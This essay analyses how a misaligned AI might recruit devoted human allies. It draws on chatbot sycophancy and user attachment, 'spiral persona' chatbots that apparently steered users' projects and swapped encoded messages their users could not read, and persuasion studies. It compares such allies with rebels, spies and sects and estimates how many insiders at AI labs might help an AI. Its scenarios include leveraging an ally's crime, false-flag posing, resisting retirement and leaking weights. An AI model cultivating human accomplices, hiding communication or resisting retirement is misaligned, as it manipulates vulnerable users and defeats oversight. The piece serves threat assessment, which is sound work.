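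Developers finish training a chatbot by having it write many answers, scoring them, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. OpenAI's April update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so their clicks can reward sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because users in a small trial liked it.

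The update was in use for only a few days, so it can explain little of GPT-4o's following. The trouble had also started before the update. In March, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to a *New York Times* investigation reprinted in The Star as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, a summary of the same investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about that spring's model, but that the company overruled the team after trials showed that users kept coming back.

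In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI later estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. OpenAI looked for signs of an exclusive attachment that damaged someone's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

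That number is uncertain. OpenAI warns that a system for detecting something so rare has to tolerate some false alarms. Suppose it wrongly flagged one in every thousand unaffected users. Those mistakes would account for 0.10 of the 0.15 percentage points, leaving about 400,000 people. The figure also covers a single week, so more people must be affected over a year. Even an accurate count would only show how many people depended on ChatGPT, and many of them may never have thought of doing anything for it.

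OpenAI also reported that its October 2025 update cut responses that fell short of its standards on emotional reliance by about 80%, partly by teaching the model to encourage contact with other people. A company that can train a chatbot to discourage attachment could presumably train one to foster it.

### The spiral personas

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) described users who went well beyond dependence. Lopez searched by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts on Reddit and a few other sites to learn what chatbots were doing with people who had lost touch with reality. In many cases, a user, nearly always of GPT-4o, announced that an AI personality had "awakened" in their chats, introduced it on forums about AI sentience with a long statement in its name, and stopped posting about their earlier interests. By the summer, some accounts posted almost nothing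 written by a human. Lopez called the characters "Spiral Personas" because so many of their messages treated the spiral as a near-sacred symbol of unity and self-awareness.

Most of these users took up a project that served the persona. They published prompts meant to bring out similar characters in other people's chatbots, saved descriptions from which a lost persona could be restored, and set up forums and websites. Many posted manifestos, often with the stated aim of getting the ideas into later models' training data. Some campaigned for AI rights, which Lopez considered the most legitimate of the projects. Others published plans for a successor to our civilisation, which Lopez found very silly. The users did all this unpaid and in their spare time, which puts them on the third rung of the ladder of support, and they kept posting even when moderators on ordinary forums shut them down.

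The timing suggests that a particular product was responsible. Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025, a few in the next three months and a surge at the start of April, which was too early for the sycophantic update to have caused it. Lopez suspects that an update on 27 March caused the surge and that a feature released on 10 April, which let ChatGPT remember past chats, contributed. The activity declined in August, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o. Some users had already broken away, most often because the chatbot told them a lie too blatant to accept.

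Lopez's method can show that such users existed but not how common they were, and the post gives no count. It names heavy use of psychedelics or cannabis, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but it has no comparison group of ordinary users. People who had similar conversations and shrugged them off would have left nothing on Reddit to find. Lopez also obtained few transcripts, and in those the user had often begun with a prompt meant to awaken a persona. A follow-up post, *Persona Parasitology*, notes that writing on the subject has been mostly descriptive and asks what the comparison with parasites would predict.

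One commenter objected to the comparison, suggesting that the users may have believed the personas were conscious beings in a precarious position and been offering them a kind of humanitarian aid. The commenter argued that studying the texts without asking what the users believed was like describing Christianity as a text that infects people and never mentioning what Christians think is true. Lopez agreed that altruism and curiosity motivated many of the users, but thought they were also acting out of an inflated self-importance that the chatbots had encouraged.

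The commenter's reading is more troubling for anyone worried about devoted allies, because a sane and generous person who believes that someone is in danger may do more than post about it. Lopez's own conduct gives this reading some support. Lopez concluded that most of the personas harmed their users, but still began archiving them and offered to run some of them in a community if funding could be found.

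### Users who came to believe, and an account that made money

Lemoine, an engineer, Samadi, a businessman, and Dawkins, a famous biologist, each came to believe through conversation that a chatbot was conscious, and Lemoine and Samadi then acted on its behalf. The belief is therefore not confined to people in distress. It also appears among heavy users. In late 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people through a month of daily use. According to the *Times* investigation carried by MIT Media Lab, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, and their chats sometimes included pet names and discussions of AI consciousness. Lonely people may use ChatGPT more, so the comparison does not show that the chatbot caused the worse outcomes.

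The *Times* also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The conversations it describes were about ghosts and suicide plans, and the users in them were not trying to help the AI.

There is only weak evidence that a model has urged people to campaign for it. UFAIR has said that its AI members asked for the group, but a chatbot inclined to agree with its user would probably agree that it needed one. Lopez writes that the personas orchestrated their users' projects, and points out that most of the users did not seem like people who would start one. That is suggestive, but nobody can tell who proposed what without more transcripts. The campaigners who tried to save GPT-4o in early 2026 said they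 were going against what it told them.

Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on X in 2024, attracted far more money than any of these personas. Its posts mixed crude jokes with a mock religion based on an obscene internet meme. Andy Ayrey, who had trained it, kept some control over what it posted. That summer the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. In October a stranger created a cryptocurrency named after the meme, and the account promoted it. In November the total value of the coins briefly passed $1 billion.

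Hardly any of this was devotion. People who bought the coin mostly hoped to sell it for more. Andreessen's gift came closest to unpaid help, but $50,000 is a small sum to a billionaire, and he seems to have been curious and amused. The episode does show a way around the commitment problem. Truth Terminal's followers did not have to trust it to pay them later, because other buyers paid them. An AI that could attract attention might reward its helpers in the same way, although they would be paid allies and would probably leave when the price fell.

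### What persuasion experiments measure

Experiments can separate the effect of an AI from the character of the people who seek it out. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paired 6,923 people with AI systems or human persuaders for short text conversations, which typically lasted 14 minutes on the political questions. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved these ratings 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

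The AI systems won by making more claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited one system to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. People could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

The donation experiment came closer to measuring action. People who had just received a £1 bonus could give any part of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked with an AI gave about 21 pence more than those who had an unrelated chat, while professional fundraisers raised donations by less than 7 pence.

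When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision about giving.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested gradual persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation by 21 points.

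They conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the political danger, because chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, makes a similar case with evidence from the American midterm elections. Only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied to its chatbots, and 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed for an hour or more, or at most about one in 300 targeted voters.

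A chatbot has much less trouble getting the attention of someone who already talks to it every evening. The covert experiment is also weaker evidence about attachment than it looks. Economic policy may seldom come up in ordinary chats, but a user who wonders whether the chatbot is conscious can ask at any time. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and that messages can be unusually effective within an existing relationship.

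*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but found no sign that an AI instructed to strengthen those beliefs did so. It might therefore be easier for an AI to weaken an employee's loyalty to a company than to build a new loyalty to itself.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk to an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The AI could raise their belief in it as well as lower it, and those it had misled reported more trust in AI than those it had corrected. But a later correction reversed the effect, and the misled participants put little of what they had heard into their mock social media posts.

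### Testing for loyalty

Persuading someone about a policy only requires changing their mind, but a devoted ally has to act when the AI needs help, possibly long after the conversation that won them over, and keep acting after hearing the other side. Giving an extra 21 pence from a study bonus straight after a ten-minute conversation doesn't test whether someone would do either.

Averages also obscure the few people who matter. If 0.15% of users become heavily attached, a sample of 3,160 would contain about five of them, and even if all five were ready to resign from their jobs for the chatbot, the average would hardly change. If a warmer chatbot doubled the rate to 0.3%, researchers would need about 15,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, more than four times Hackenburg's whole pool for two groups together.

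A proper test would randomly assign consenting adults to use either a warm chatbot that remembers them or an equally capable but plainer one for several months. Months after the chats had ended, the researchers would tell both groups that the service was closing. They would then measure how much of their own money and time people gave up to keep it, and whether they would break a harmless rule of the study because the chatbot asked them to. Before these measurements, half of each group would read a good argument that the chatbot had said the same flattering things to everyone. Finally, the researchers would replace the chatbot with a different model that imitated it, to see whether the loyalty carried over.

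Making thousands of people dependent on a chatbot for an experiment would be hard to justify to an ethics committee. But AI companies already show different versions of their models to randomly chosen users before a release. OpenAI could have checked whether users given the warmer version were more likely to protest, cancel or write to the company a year later. If it did, it has not published the results.

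### By-product or purpose

Nearly all the evidence is consistent with devotion being a by-product of training models to please. People rewarded agreeable answers, OpenAI trained on their reactions and tracked whether they came back, and some users became attached. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A chatbot that has learned to flatter may be doing something cruder than either, producing whatever earned approval before.

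An AI that sought devotion on purpose would probably behave differently. It would put more effort into an engineer at an AI company than into a lonely teenager, keep pressing its cause even when this annoyed the user, and try to hide these efforts from its developers. None of the cases shows a model selecting people for their usefulness. The spiral personas mostly attached themselves to whoever was there, and the users were hobbyists posting on Reddit.

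One exchange that Lopez found comes closer to concealment. Two personas were exchanging messages through their users when they switched to encoded text that the users probably could not read. Lopez decoded the messages and found that they included commitments to non-violence and the preservation of life. Lopez does not rule out a clumsy attempt to lay the groundwork for a takeover, but thinks the personas were most likely not malicious and the pattern mostly emerged unintentionally. Similarly, in Kulveit's account of successionism, an idea can spread without anyone intending it, because of what it does for the people who hold it.

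Devotion that arises as a by-product can still be useful to a misaligned model, which might inherit millions of attached users from a predecessor that was merely eager to please. Lopez also worries that later models will learn from their training data that the August 2025 campaign brought GPT-4o back, and conclude that devoted users can stop a retirement. The same data now includes the campaign's failure in February 2026.

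Developers can make models less able to mislead people. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, telling a model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. But such an instruction works only if the model follows it, and a misaligned AI looking for allies would have a reason to ignore it.

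## Judging how reliable people who act from conviction are

An AI with devoted allies, gained on purpose or by accident, would need them to act at the right moment, keep quiet about it, and carry on after colleagues argued with them or the police visited. No AI has yet depended on people in this way. The nearest evidence comes from people committed to human causes, in public services, rebel armies, spy rings, strict religious groups and communist parties.

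The comparison with rebels is weakest on trust. A rebel may come from his commander's village and have watched him under fire, whereas an AI's ally has little to judge it by except text that the AI may have written to please that reader. But an AI could talk privately with every supporter at any hour, which no commander could do. It might therefore keep its supporters better than a human cause does, and then lose them faster once they learned something new about it.

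### Workers who share the mission

Economists have worked out what conviction is worth to someone who needs a job done. Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, model workers who care about what their employer is trying to achieve, such as doctors committed to saving lives. A project either succeeds or fails, and the chance of success equals the worker's effort, e, a number between 0 and 1. Effort costs the worker e²/2, so each addition is more tiring than the last. The employer cannot observe effort, only the result, and offers a bonus, b, for success on top of a fixed wage. A worker who shares the employer's mission also gets satisfaction from success, worth θ (the Greek letter theta). The worker's expected gain from trying is e(b + θ) − e²/2, which is largest when

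e = b + θ

Conviction therefore replaces bonus money one for one. If success is worth π to the employer, the expected profit before the wage is (π − b)(b + θ). For a worker with no better offer elsewhere, it is largest when

b = (π − θ)/2

and the employer should pay no bonus at all if θ is as large as π.

If π = 0.6, a worker who cares only about money (θ = 0) gets a bonus of 0.3 and supplies effort of 0.3, while a worker with θ = 0.2 gets a bonus of only 0.2 but supplies effort of 0.4. The employer keeps this advantage only while its mission matches the worker's. If the employer changes course, so that θ falls to zero while the bonus stays at 0.2, the second worker's effort drops to 0.2, below the first worker's 0.3. Besley and Ghatak use this to explain why a public service can become demoralized when a new government changes its aims, as they think Britain's did under Margaret Thatcher.

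An AI that has no money now and can't make anyone trust its promises has to set the bonus, b, at zero. Its ally's effort then equals θ, the strength of the ally's conviction, and if that conviction disappears, there is no bonus to keep the ally working.

Besley and Ghatak assume that employers and workers can see each other's aims perfectly, but an AI's ally can see only what the AI presents. In one of their examples, an employer does best by adopting a mission halfway between its own and the worker's. A deceptive AI would not have to compromise. It could describe its happiness to a utilitarian and profess love to a lonely user, and each would think the match was perfect until they compared what it had told them.

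### Recruits who came for the cause and recruits who came for loot

For *Inside Rebellion* (2006), the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein interviewed nearly two hundred fighters and civilians in Uganda, Mozambique and Peru to learn why some rebel armies brutalise civilians and others show restraint. He begins with the problem that recruits know how committed they are and their leaders don't, which an AI would also face. He calls people who will accept hardship now in return for rewards after victory "investors", and people who want something straight away "consumers".

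A rebel group with money from drugs or a foreign patron can pay its recruits, which attracts people seeking short-term gain. *Resources and the Information Problem in Rebel Recruitment* describes such groups as "flooded with opportunistic joiners". A poor group can offer only promises in return for the danger, so few people join except those committed to the cause.

Weinstein compares four groups. Uganda's National Resistance Army organised around ethnic ties, and Peru's Shining Path around ideology. Both kept discipline and chose their victims selectively. Renamo, in Mozambique, had a foreign patron, and the Shining Path's committee in the Upper Huallaga Valley was funded by the drug trade. Both abused civilians widely. The Peruvian comparison is the most persuasive, because the committee belonged to the same movement as the rest of the Shining Path but had much more money. Still, four groups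 is a small sample, and Weinstein chose wars in which the state was neither very strong nor absent.

The committed rebels were disciplined but still violent. A Ugandan villager told Weinstein that the rebels took informers into the forest for political instruction and killed those who still refused to support them.

Unlike devoted allies, Weinstein's investors expect to gain from victory. They believe their leaders' promises because they share an ethnicity, religion or ideology with them. Conviction can therefore ease the commitment problem among people who already trust one another. An AI has no relatives or home village, so it would have to build that trust on ideas or affection.

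If word got out that an AI with plenty of money paid well, people would profess whatever beliefs the job seemed to require, and the AI would struggle to tell them from real believers or undercover police. Weinstein also finds that movements of committed recruits are vulnerable to shocks that change their membership. Once such a movement drifts towards opportunism, it seldom recovers.

Why people join may matter less than what happens to them afterwards. Gates (2017) reports in *Membership matters* that rebel groups that force people to join keep their members at least as well as groups that rely on volunteers. An AI could use some of the same methods to keep a volunteer. Someone who copied a file out of love for a model has committed a crime that the model knows about, and could keep working out of fear of exposure after that love fades.

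### What moved American spies

Spies resemble insiders at an AI company more closely than rebels do, since spies and insiders both work alone among colleagues who trust them. Herbig (2017) used published sources to study 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences, and coded each person's sole or primary motive. The US Defense Department's personnel security research centre, PERSEREC, published the study as *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*.

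| Began spying | People | Money | Divided loyalties | Disgruntlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 44% | 22% | 17% |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 63% | 18% | 7% |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 37% | 35% | 15% |
| All | 209 | 49% | 25% | 13% |

Money was the main motive for 102 people and divided loyalties for 52. "Divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause before the United States, so it includes people who loved a homeland as well as people who believed in communism. The share moved by ideas alone must therefore be smaller than 25%.

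Much of the recent growth seems to come from ties to a homeland. According to History News Network's *A Spy's Motivation*, the 2008 edition of Herbig's study found that divided loyalty was the sole or main motive in about half of the cases since 1990, usually among naturalised citizens with roots abroad. The 2017 edition, which counts more kinds of offence, such as leaks and illegal exports, gives a figure of 35%. An AI has no homeland for people to be loyal to, so neither figure is a good guide to how many people would spy for it.

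Only 20 of the 209 acted from divided loyalties alone. Just over half had more than one motive, as did two-thirds of those who began spying since 1990. Herbig's main example is Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman whose chief motive for spying for China was money, followed by loyalty to China and the thrill. Disgruntlement is often a secondary motive. An engineer who helps an AI might likewise combine real concern for it with anger over a missed promotion, and might not know which mattered more.

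These percentages could be too high or too low. Herbig warns that spies justify themselves after their capture, and ideals sound better than greed in court. But her study can include only people whose offences came to light, and a spy who takes no money may be harder to find. Her data also don't show whether believers make better spies than mercenaries, because she did not compare how long each group lasted or how much it handed over.

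### Why demanding groups lose fewer members

A secret organisation can survive a lazy member but may not survive one who reveals its secrets. In *Religion, Terrorism and Public Goods* (2008), the economist Eli Berman and the political scientist David Laitin ask why some religious militant groups have so little trouble with members who talk. They start from the older puzzle of why many peaceful sects forbid ordinary pleasures and require members to give up years of their lives. The economist Laurence Iannaccone had argued that these demands deter people who want the help that members of a strict sect give one another with schooling, health care and money, but would give none in return.

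It also puts off people with good prospects elsewhere, who would have the strongest reasons to leave later. The members who remain need the group and depend on one another. Suppose the police offer $50,000 for information. A man whose family gets schooling, medicine and protection worth $100,000 from the group would lose by accepting, while a man who only attends its meetings and values them at $500 would gain a great deal.

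Berman and Laitin apply this to violence. Hamas, Hezbollah and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have very similar theologies of holy war, but only Hamas and Hezbollah run schools, clinics and charities, and those two have carried out deadlier suicide attacks. Berman and Laitin conclude that theology is overrated as an explanation. In the published version of their article, they add that the main obstacle to such attacks is the danger that other operatives will defect, rather than the difficulty of finding someone willing to die.

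Three organisations are too few to settle the question, and they differed in other ways besides the services they provided. For example, Iran spent over $100 million a year on institutions affiliated with Hezbollah between 1982 and 1987, and such a rich backer gives a group other advantages. But evidence from peaceful sects also supports the theory. Iannaccone found that stricter Christian denominations provide more for their members.

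By this standard, the communities around AI models are loose. Anyone can post under a hashtag, nobody has to give anything up, and a member who leaves loses little more than some online company. If an AI recruited conspirators from such a group, some of them would probably inform on it. The group would become much harder to infiltrate if the AI or its supporters began to provide housing, jobs or medical help and expected members to cut themselves off from outsiders in return.

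A user who is deeply attached to a chatbot is already in a similar position, even without a group. The chatbot provides the companionship, and someone who has let friendships lapse for it has fewer friends to go back to.

### When the cause disappoints

In February 1956 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told a closed session of the party congress that Stalin had persecuted and killed loyal communists. That November Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary. Members of Western communist parties had defended the Soviet Union for years, and some had damaged their careers by doing so. Many of them now left. Peter Fryer, whom the British party's newspaper had sent to Budapest, resigned after it refused to print what he had seen. The historian E. P. Thompson left the party but kept campaigning as a socialist. Another historian, Eric Hobsbawm, joined a public protest over Hungary but remained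 a member for decades.

Most of these people had already heard the accusations against Stalin from newspapers they considered hostile, but believed them when Khrushchev made them. People like Thompson kept their ideals when they left the party. In the devoted ally's formula, V (how much they valued the cause) stayed high, while s (the chance that this party's success would bring it about) fell sharply.

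*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the American psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, suggested that disappointment can make believers more zealous. It described a group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who believed she received messages from extraterrestrials. She had predicted that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. One follower, the physician Charles Laughead, lost his job over his efforts to spread the message.

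No saucer arrived. Early that morning Martin received a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that the flood would not happen. According to the book, believers who had previously avoided publicity now called the newspapers and sought converts. Festinger and his colleagues attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that events contradict. They argued that people who had given up a great deal for a belief, and had friends who shared it, would relieve the discomfort by persuading others.

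*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) uses newly unsealed papers from Festinger's archive to argue that the book's central claims are false and that Festinger and his co-authors knew it. If those claims were true, an AI could let its followers down badly and end up with keener ones. But Martin's group had been recruiting for months before the prophecy failed. Laughead had sent announcements to dozens of publications, at least one of which printed them, and Martin had tried to win over local high school students until the police took an interest. After the failure, she recanted and the group dissolved.

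Kelly also shows that the book treated similar events differently. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prediction to a cemetery plot salesman who came to her house. The book presents this as part of a period with little recruiting. On 18 December, an air force sergeant called and Martin lectured him for an hour and a half, which the book presents as an example of energetic recruiting.

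The psychologists and their paid observers had also joined the group, posing as believers, and Martin had come to revere Riecken as "the favorite son of the Most God". When the saucers failed to come, Riecken mocked her first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken begged for help with his doubts. "I've cut every bridge," Laughead answered. "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken went back inside and announced that his faith had returned, and Martin, who had been in despair, began to write the message that the flood would not happen.

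Kelly's argument is strong because much of it rests on the psychologists' own notes, and it also fits later research. Studies of a Pentecostal group and a Baha'i group found no surge in recruiting after a failed prophecy, and two studies of the Jehovah's Witnesses found that recruiting fell. Kelly adds that scholars have overestimated how many groups survive, since groups that collapse at once leave less evidence to study. Two of the five groups that one influential review listed as survivors had disintegrated immediately. The theory of cognitive dissonance may still be true in general, since Martin's group was only one of the cases behind it, but that case does not support it.

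Laughead's answer may still describe something real, even though Riecken coaxed it out of him. Laughead had lost his job and his reputation, so admitting a mistake would have been more painful for him than for someone who had only attended meetings. An AI that disappointed its followers would probably lose most of them and keep a few of those who had sacrificed the most, perhaps including an employee who had broken the law for it.

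### How an AI's allies could fail it

These cases, and the short history of people's attachment to chatbots, suggest six ways devoted allies could let an AI down. Most would leave signs an outsider could notice.

| What goes wrong | Where something like it has happened | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| The ally's idea of the AI proves false | Communists in 1956; chatbot users who caught their persona in a blatant lie | Supporters compare transcripts, ask for proof or argue over how to explain bad news |
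| A new model replaces the one they loved | GPT-4o's supporters, who rejected warmer successors | People mourn the old model and test the new one for missing habits |
| Allies split over which AI deserves support | Some users wanted GPT-5.1 back while others called it cold | Rival petitions, and quarrels over which AIs are conscious |
| They act rashly or talk | Blake Lemoine at Google; Martin's group | Leaked screenshots, deadlines, appeals to the press |
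| They want a say | Public servants who resist a government's new aims | Supporters attach conditions to their help or ask for explanations |
| They stop when the cost is personal | Nearly 24,000 signatures for GPT-4o, and about thirty people at the vigil | Many declarations, few resignations, excuses as the date approaches |

An AI could benefit from an ally's false belief about it for as long as the ally held that belief. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, sold secrets to Kuo that he believed were going to Taiwan but were going to China. An AI that posed as a model people loved more would be using the same trick, which intelligence officers call a false flag.

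A developer may replace the model that an ally is attached to. Human causes seldom face this problem in the same form, because a party that loses its leader keeps its name, members and programme. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT 21 months after its release, so an ally attached to one model may have less than two years to help it. After that, the ally may want revenge or the model's return, and neither would help whichever AI was then seeking power.

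Allies who want a say in what the AI does would bring back part of the commitment problem. A believer is more likely than a paid ally to ask what will happen to people after the AI wins, and may refuse to go on without an answer. The AI would then have to promise something, such as safety for humans or freedom for other AIs, and the believer would have the same reasons as a paid ally to doubt that it would keep the promise.

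Conviction also makes people talk. Believers want to convince others, as Lemoine did, whereas a paid spy has no reason to. People who want converts are also easy to infiltrate. Martin's followers let in three psychologists and their assistants and came to see one of them as almost a saint. A police officer or a company investigator might have got in just as easily.

An ally the AI can't rely on can still be dangerous to everyone else. The AI's plan might require its helper inside a company to do nothing for a year. But a frightened helper who heard that the AI would be retired the next day might publish its weights unasked, and copies of the AI would then be running all over the world.

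Personal risk would probably stop most people. *Rebel Motivations and Repression* argues that repression works better against rebels with psychological motives than against those who want spoils. One reason may be that when danger scares off some rebels, the rest get a larger share of the loot. The satisfaction of taking part does not grow when others leave, and may shrink when friends drop out. People who joined an AI's cause for the comradeship could therefore leave quickly, in groups, after the first arrests.

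### Where conviction beats pay

Some jobs suit a believer better than someone working for pay, especially jobs that involve a long wait. Suppose an AI promises a technician a fortune in ten years, and each year there is a 10% chance that its developers will delete it or that it will fail in some other way. The chance that it lasts all ten years is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the promise loses nearly two-thirds of its value even if the technician is sure the AI would keep its word. A devoted ally faces the same odds but has the satisfaction of serving the cause in the meantime.

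Governments have had agents who acted from conviction. Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba from the 1980s until her arrest in 2001 because she objected to American policy in Latin America, and took little money beyond expenses. Herbig mentions Chi Mak, an engineer at a defence contractor who passed information to China for decades as a sleeper agent.

People who act from conviction also leave less evidence. Herbig lists financial analysis among the ways investigators uncover spies. A hidden FBI camera filmed Kuo pushing folded banknotes into Bergersen's shirt pocket, and that recording would not exist if Bergersen had worked for nothing. Of the 209 people Herbig studied, 24, or about one in nine, acted from ideology or divided loyalties and sought no payment. An unpaid ally of an AI would have no unexplained deposits, and the only incriminating evidence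 might be a long record of conversations with a chatbot, which millions of innocent people also have.

Conviction is also an advantage when the risk is high, though less clearly. A believer may accept a danger that no credible offer would compensate for, but such people are rare.

People loyal to an idea, such as successionists and some AI rights advocates, are more reliable over long waits than users attached to a model, because an idea can outlive any model, while attached users can be relied on only as long as their model is commercially available. Nearly all the failures in the table also take time to develop, since an ally has to discover the lie, fall out with the others, grow tired or confide in a friend. An insider who agrees to approve one request and does it the same afternoon may regret it by the following week, but the AI no longer needs the help by then.

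## Estimating how many allies an AI could use

The number of allies an AI could use depends on the job. Getting one request approved takes one person and an afternoon, but changing a law takes thousands of people who stay interested for years. Once the job is clear, the estimate is a chain of multiplications that starts from a population, such as a chatbot's users or an AI company's staff:

allies = population × share who sympathise × share who act × share who accept real loss × share placed to make a difference × share who persist

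Each share is a fraction of the people left after the previous step, so the share who accept real loss is a fraction of those who already act. On the ladder of support, sympathising is the bottom rung, acting covers the next two, and accepting real loss covers the top two. Being well placed depends on a person's job, and persisting depends on how long the task lasts, so neither has a rung.

### Users of GPT-4o

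GPT-4o's users are a good test of the method because data exist for its first two steps. OpenAI said that 0.1% of its users still chose GPT-4o each day when it announced the model's retirement, which is about 800,000 people on the higher reading of that figure. The main petition had about 22,000 signatures a week after the retirement, equal to 2.8% of those 800,000, and 6,270 accounts posted under #keep4o, equal to 0.8%.

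| Step | Share | People left | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use ChatGPT | | 800 million | Reported |
| Sympathise (chose GPT-4o) | 0.1% | 800,000 | OpenAI's percentage, unclear base |
| Act (signed the petition) | 2.8% | 22,000 | Counted |
| Accept real loss | 1% | 220 | Assumed |
| Placed to make a difference | 10% | 22 | Assumed |
| Persist | 50% | 11 | Assumed |

The 10% figure is based on the assumption that the AI wants something many capable adults could do, such as renting servers in their own name and maintaining them. Eleven people might be enough for that. Using the posting accounts instead of the signatures gives an estimate of about three people.

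An AI that needs an ally inside a leading lab would probably not find one among the petition's signers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together have roughly 26,000 staff, about 0.003% of 800 million users. If the signers were as likely as other users to work at these labs, we would expect fewer than one of the 22,000 to work there, and the chance that any signer both worked there and would accept real loss is under 1%. Lab staff may be much more interested in AI models than the average user, but if they were ten times as likely to sign, the chance would still be only about 7%.

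Both measured ratios have faults. The signatures come to 22% of daily users instead of 2.8% if OpenAI's figure is read as 100,000 people, the lower reading. More people must also have used the model over a month than on any one day. Some signers may never have used it, and anyone with two email addresses could probably sign twice. On X, one person can run several accounts, and a few accounts may have used the hashtag to mock the campaign. The count of accounts also covers eight months, beginning in August 2025, when far more people were annoyed about losing GPT-4o.

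The 22,000 is a count of signatures, so uncertainty about the base doesn't affect it. That uncertainty does affect estimates that apply the ratio to another model. If a future model has 5 million attached users when its developer retires it, about 140,000 of them would sign a petition at a rate of 2.8%, and 1.1 million would at 22%.

A poorly chosen starting population can distort the estimate even more. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about one in ten American adults say they ever use chatbots for emotional support. That is some 26 million people, more than twenty times the 1.2 million weekly ChatGPT users worldwide who OpenAI estimates show signs of heightened attachment. Pew also found that roughly one in four American adults use chatbots daily. Either group could serve as the starting population, but most of its members are far from being sympathisers,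 so the share applied next would have to be tiny.

### Insiders at three companies

The staff figure of 26,259 comes from Andrew Trask, an AI researcher who looked up the companies on LinkedIn on 28 July 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces Trask's numbers: 5,567 at Anthropic, 10,473 at OpenAI and 10,219 at Google DeepMind.

The OpenAI figure looks high. According to Tetley (2026), the *Financial Times* reported in March that the company had about 4,500 employees and wanted about 8,000 by the end of the year. LinkedIn profiles are self-reported, and some people may leave an old job listed or describe a contract as employment. Using 4,500 for OpenAI would lower the total by nearly a quarter, to about 20,300. That error is small compared with the others. The count also leaves out Meta, xAI, the Chinese labs and the cloud companies that store models' weights.

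The range for the share who sympathise comes from Critch's estimate of 1% to 10% of AI developers. The other four ranges are guesses, each with a high end ten times its low end. Each middle figure is roughly the geometric mean of the two ends, so the middle of 1% to 10% is 3%.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 26,259 | 26,259 | 26,259 |
| Sympathise | 1%: 263 | 3%: 788 | 10%: 2,626 |
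| Act | 3%: 8 | 10%: 79 | 30%: 788 |
| Accept real loss | 1%: 0.08 | 3%: 2.4 | 10%: 79 |
| Placed to make a difference | 3%: 0.002 | 10%: 0.24 | 30%: 24 |
| Persist | 10%: 0.0002 | 30%: 0.07 | 100%: 24 |

The estimate ranges from 24 people down to about one chance in 4,000 that there is even one, because it multiplies five shares that each vary tenfold, giving a range of 100,000 to 1. The middle estimate, 0.07 people, means roughly a 7% chance that such a person works at one of the three companies. It is reasonable to assume that 100% would persist if the job takes an afternoon, but even 10% may be too high if it takes five years.

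Both ends of the range are unlikely, because every guess would have to be wrong in the same direction. If each share is as likely to fall in the lower part of its range as in the upper part (for example, between 1% and 3% as between 3% and 10%), and the errors are unrelated, the answer has a 90% chance of lying between roughly 0.006 and 0.9. Its average is about 0.2, three times the middle result, because the high possibilities are much further from zero than the low ones. A security team should plan around the average, since the unlikely cases with several allies account for most of the expected harm.

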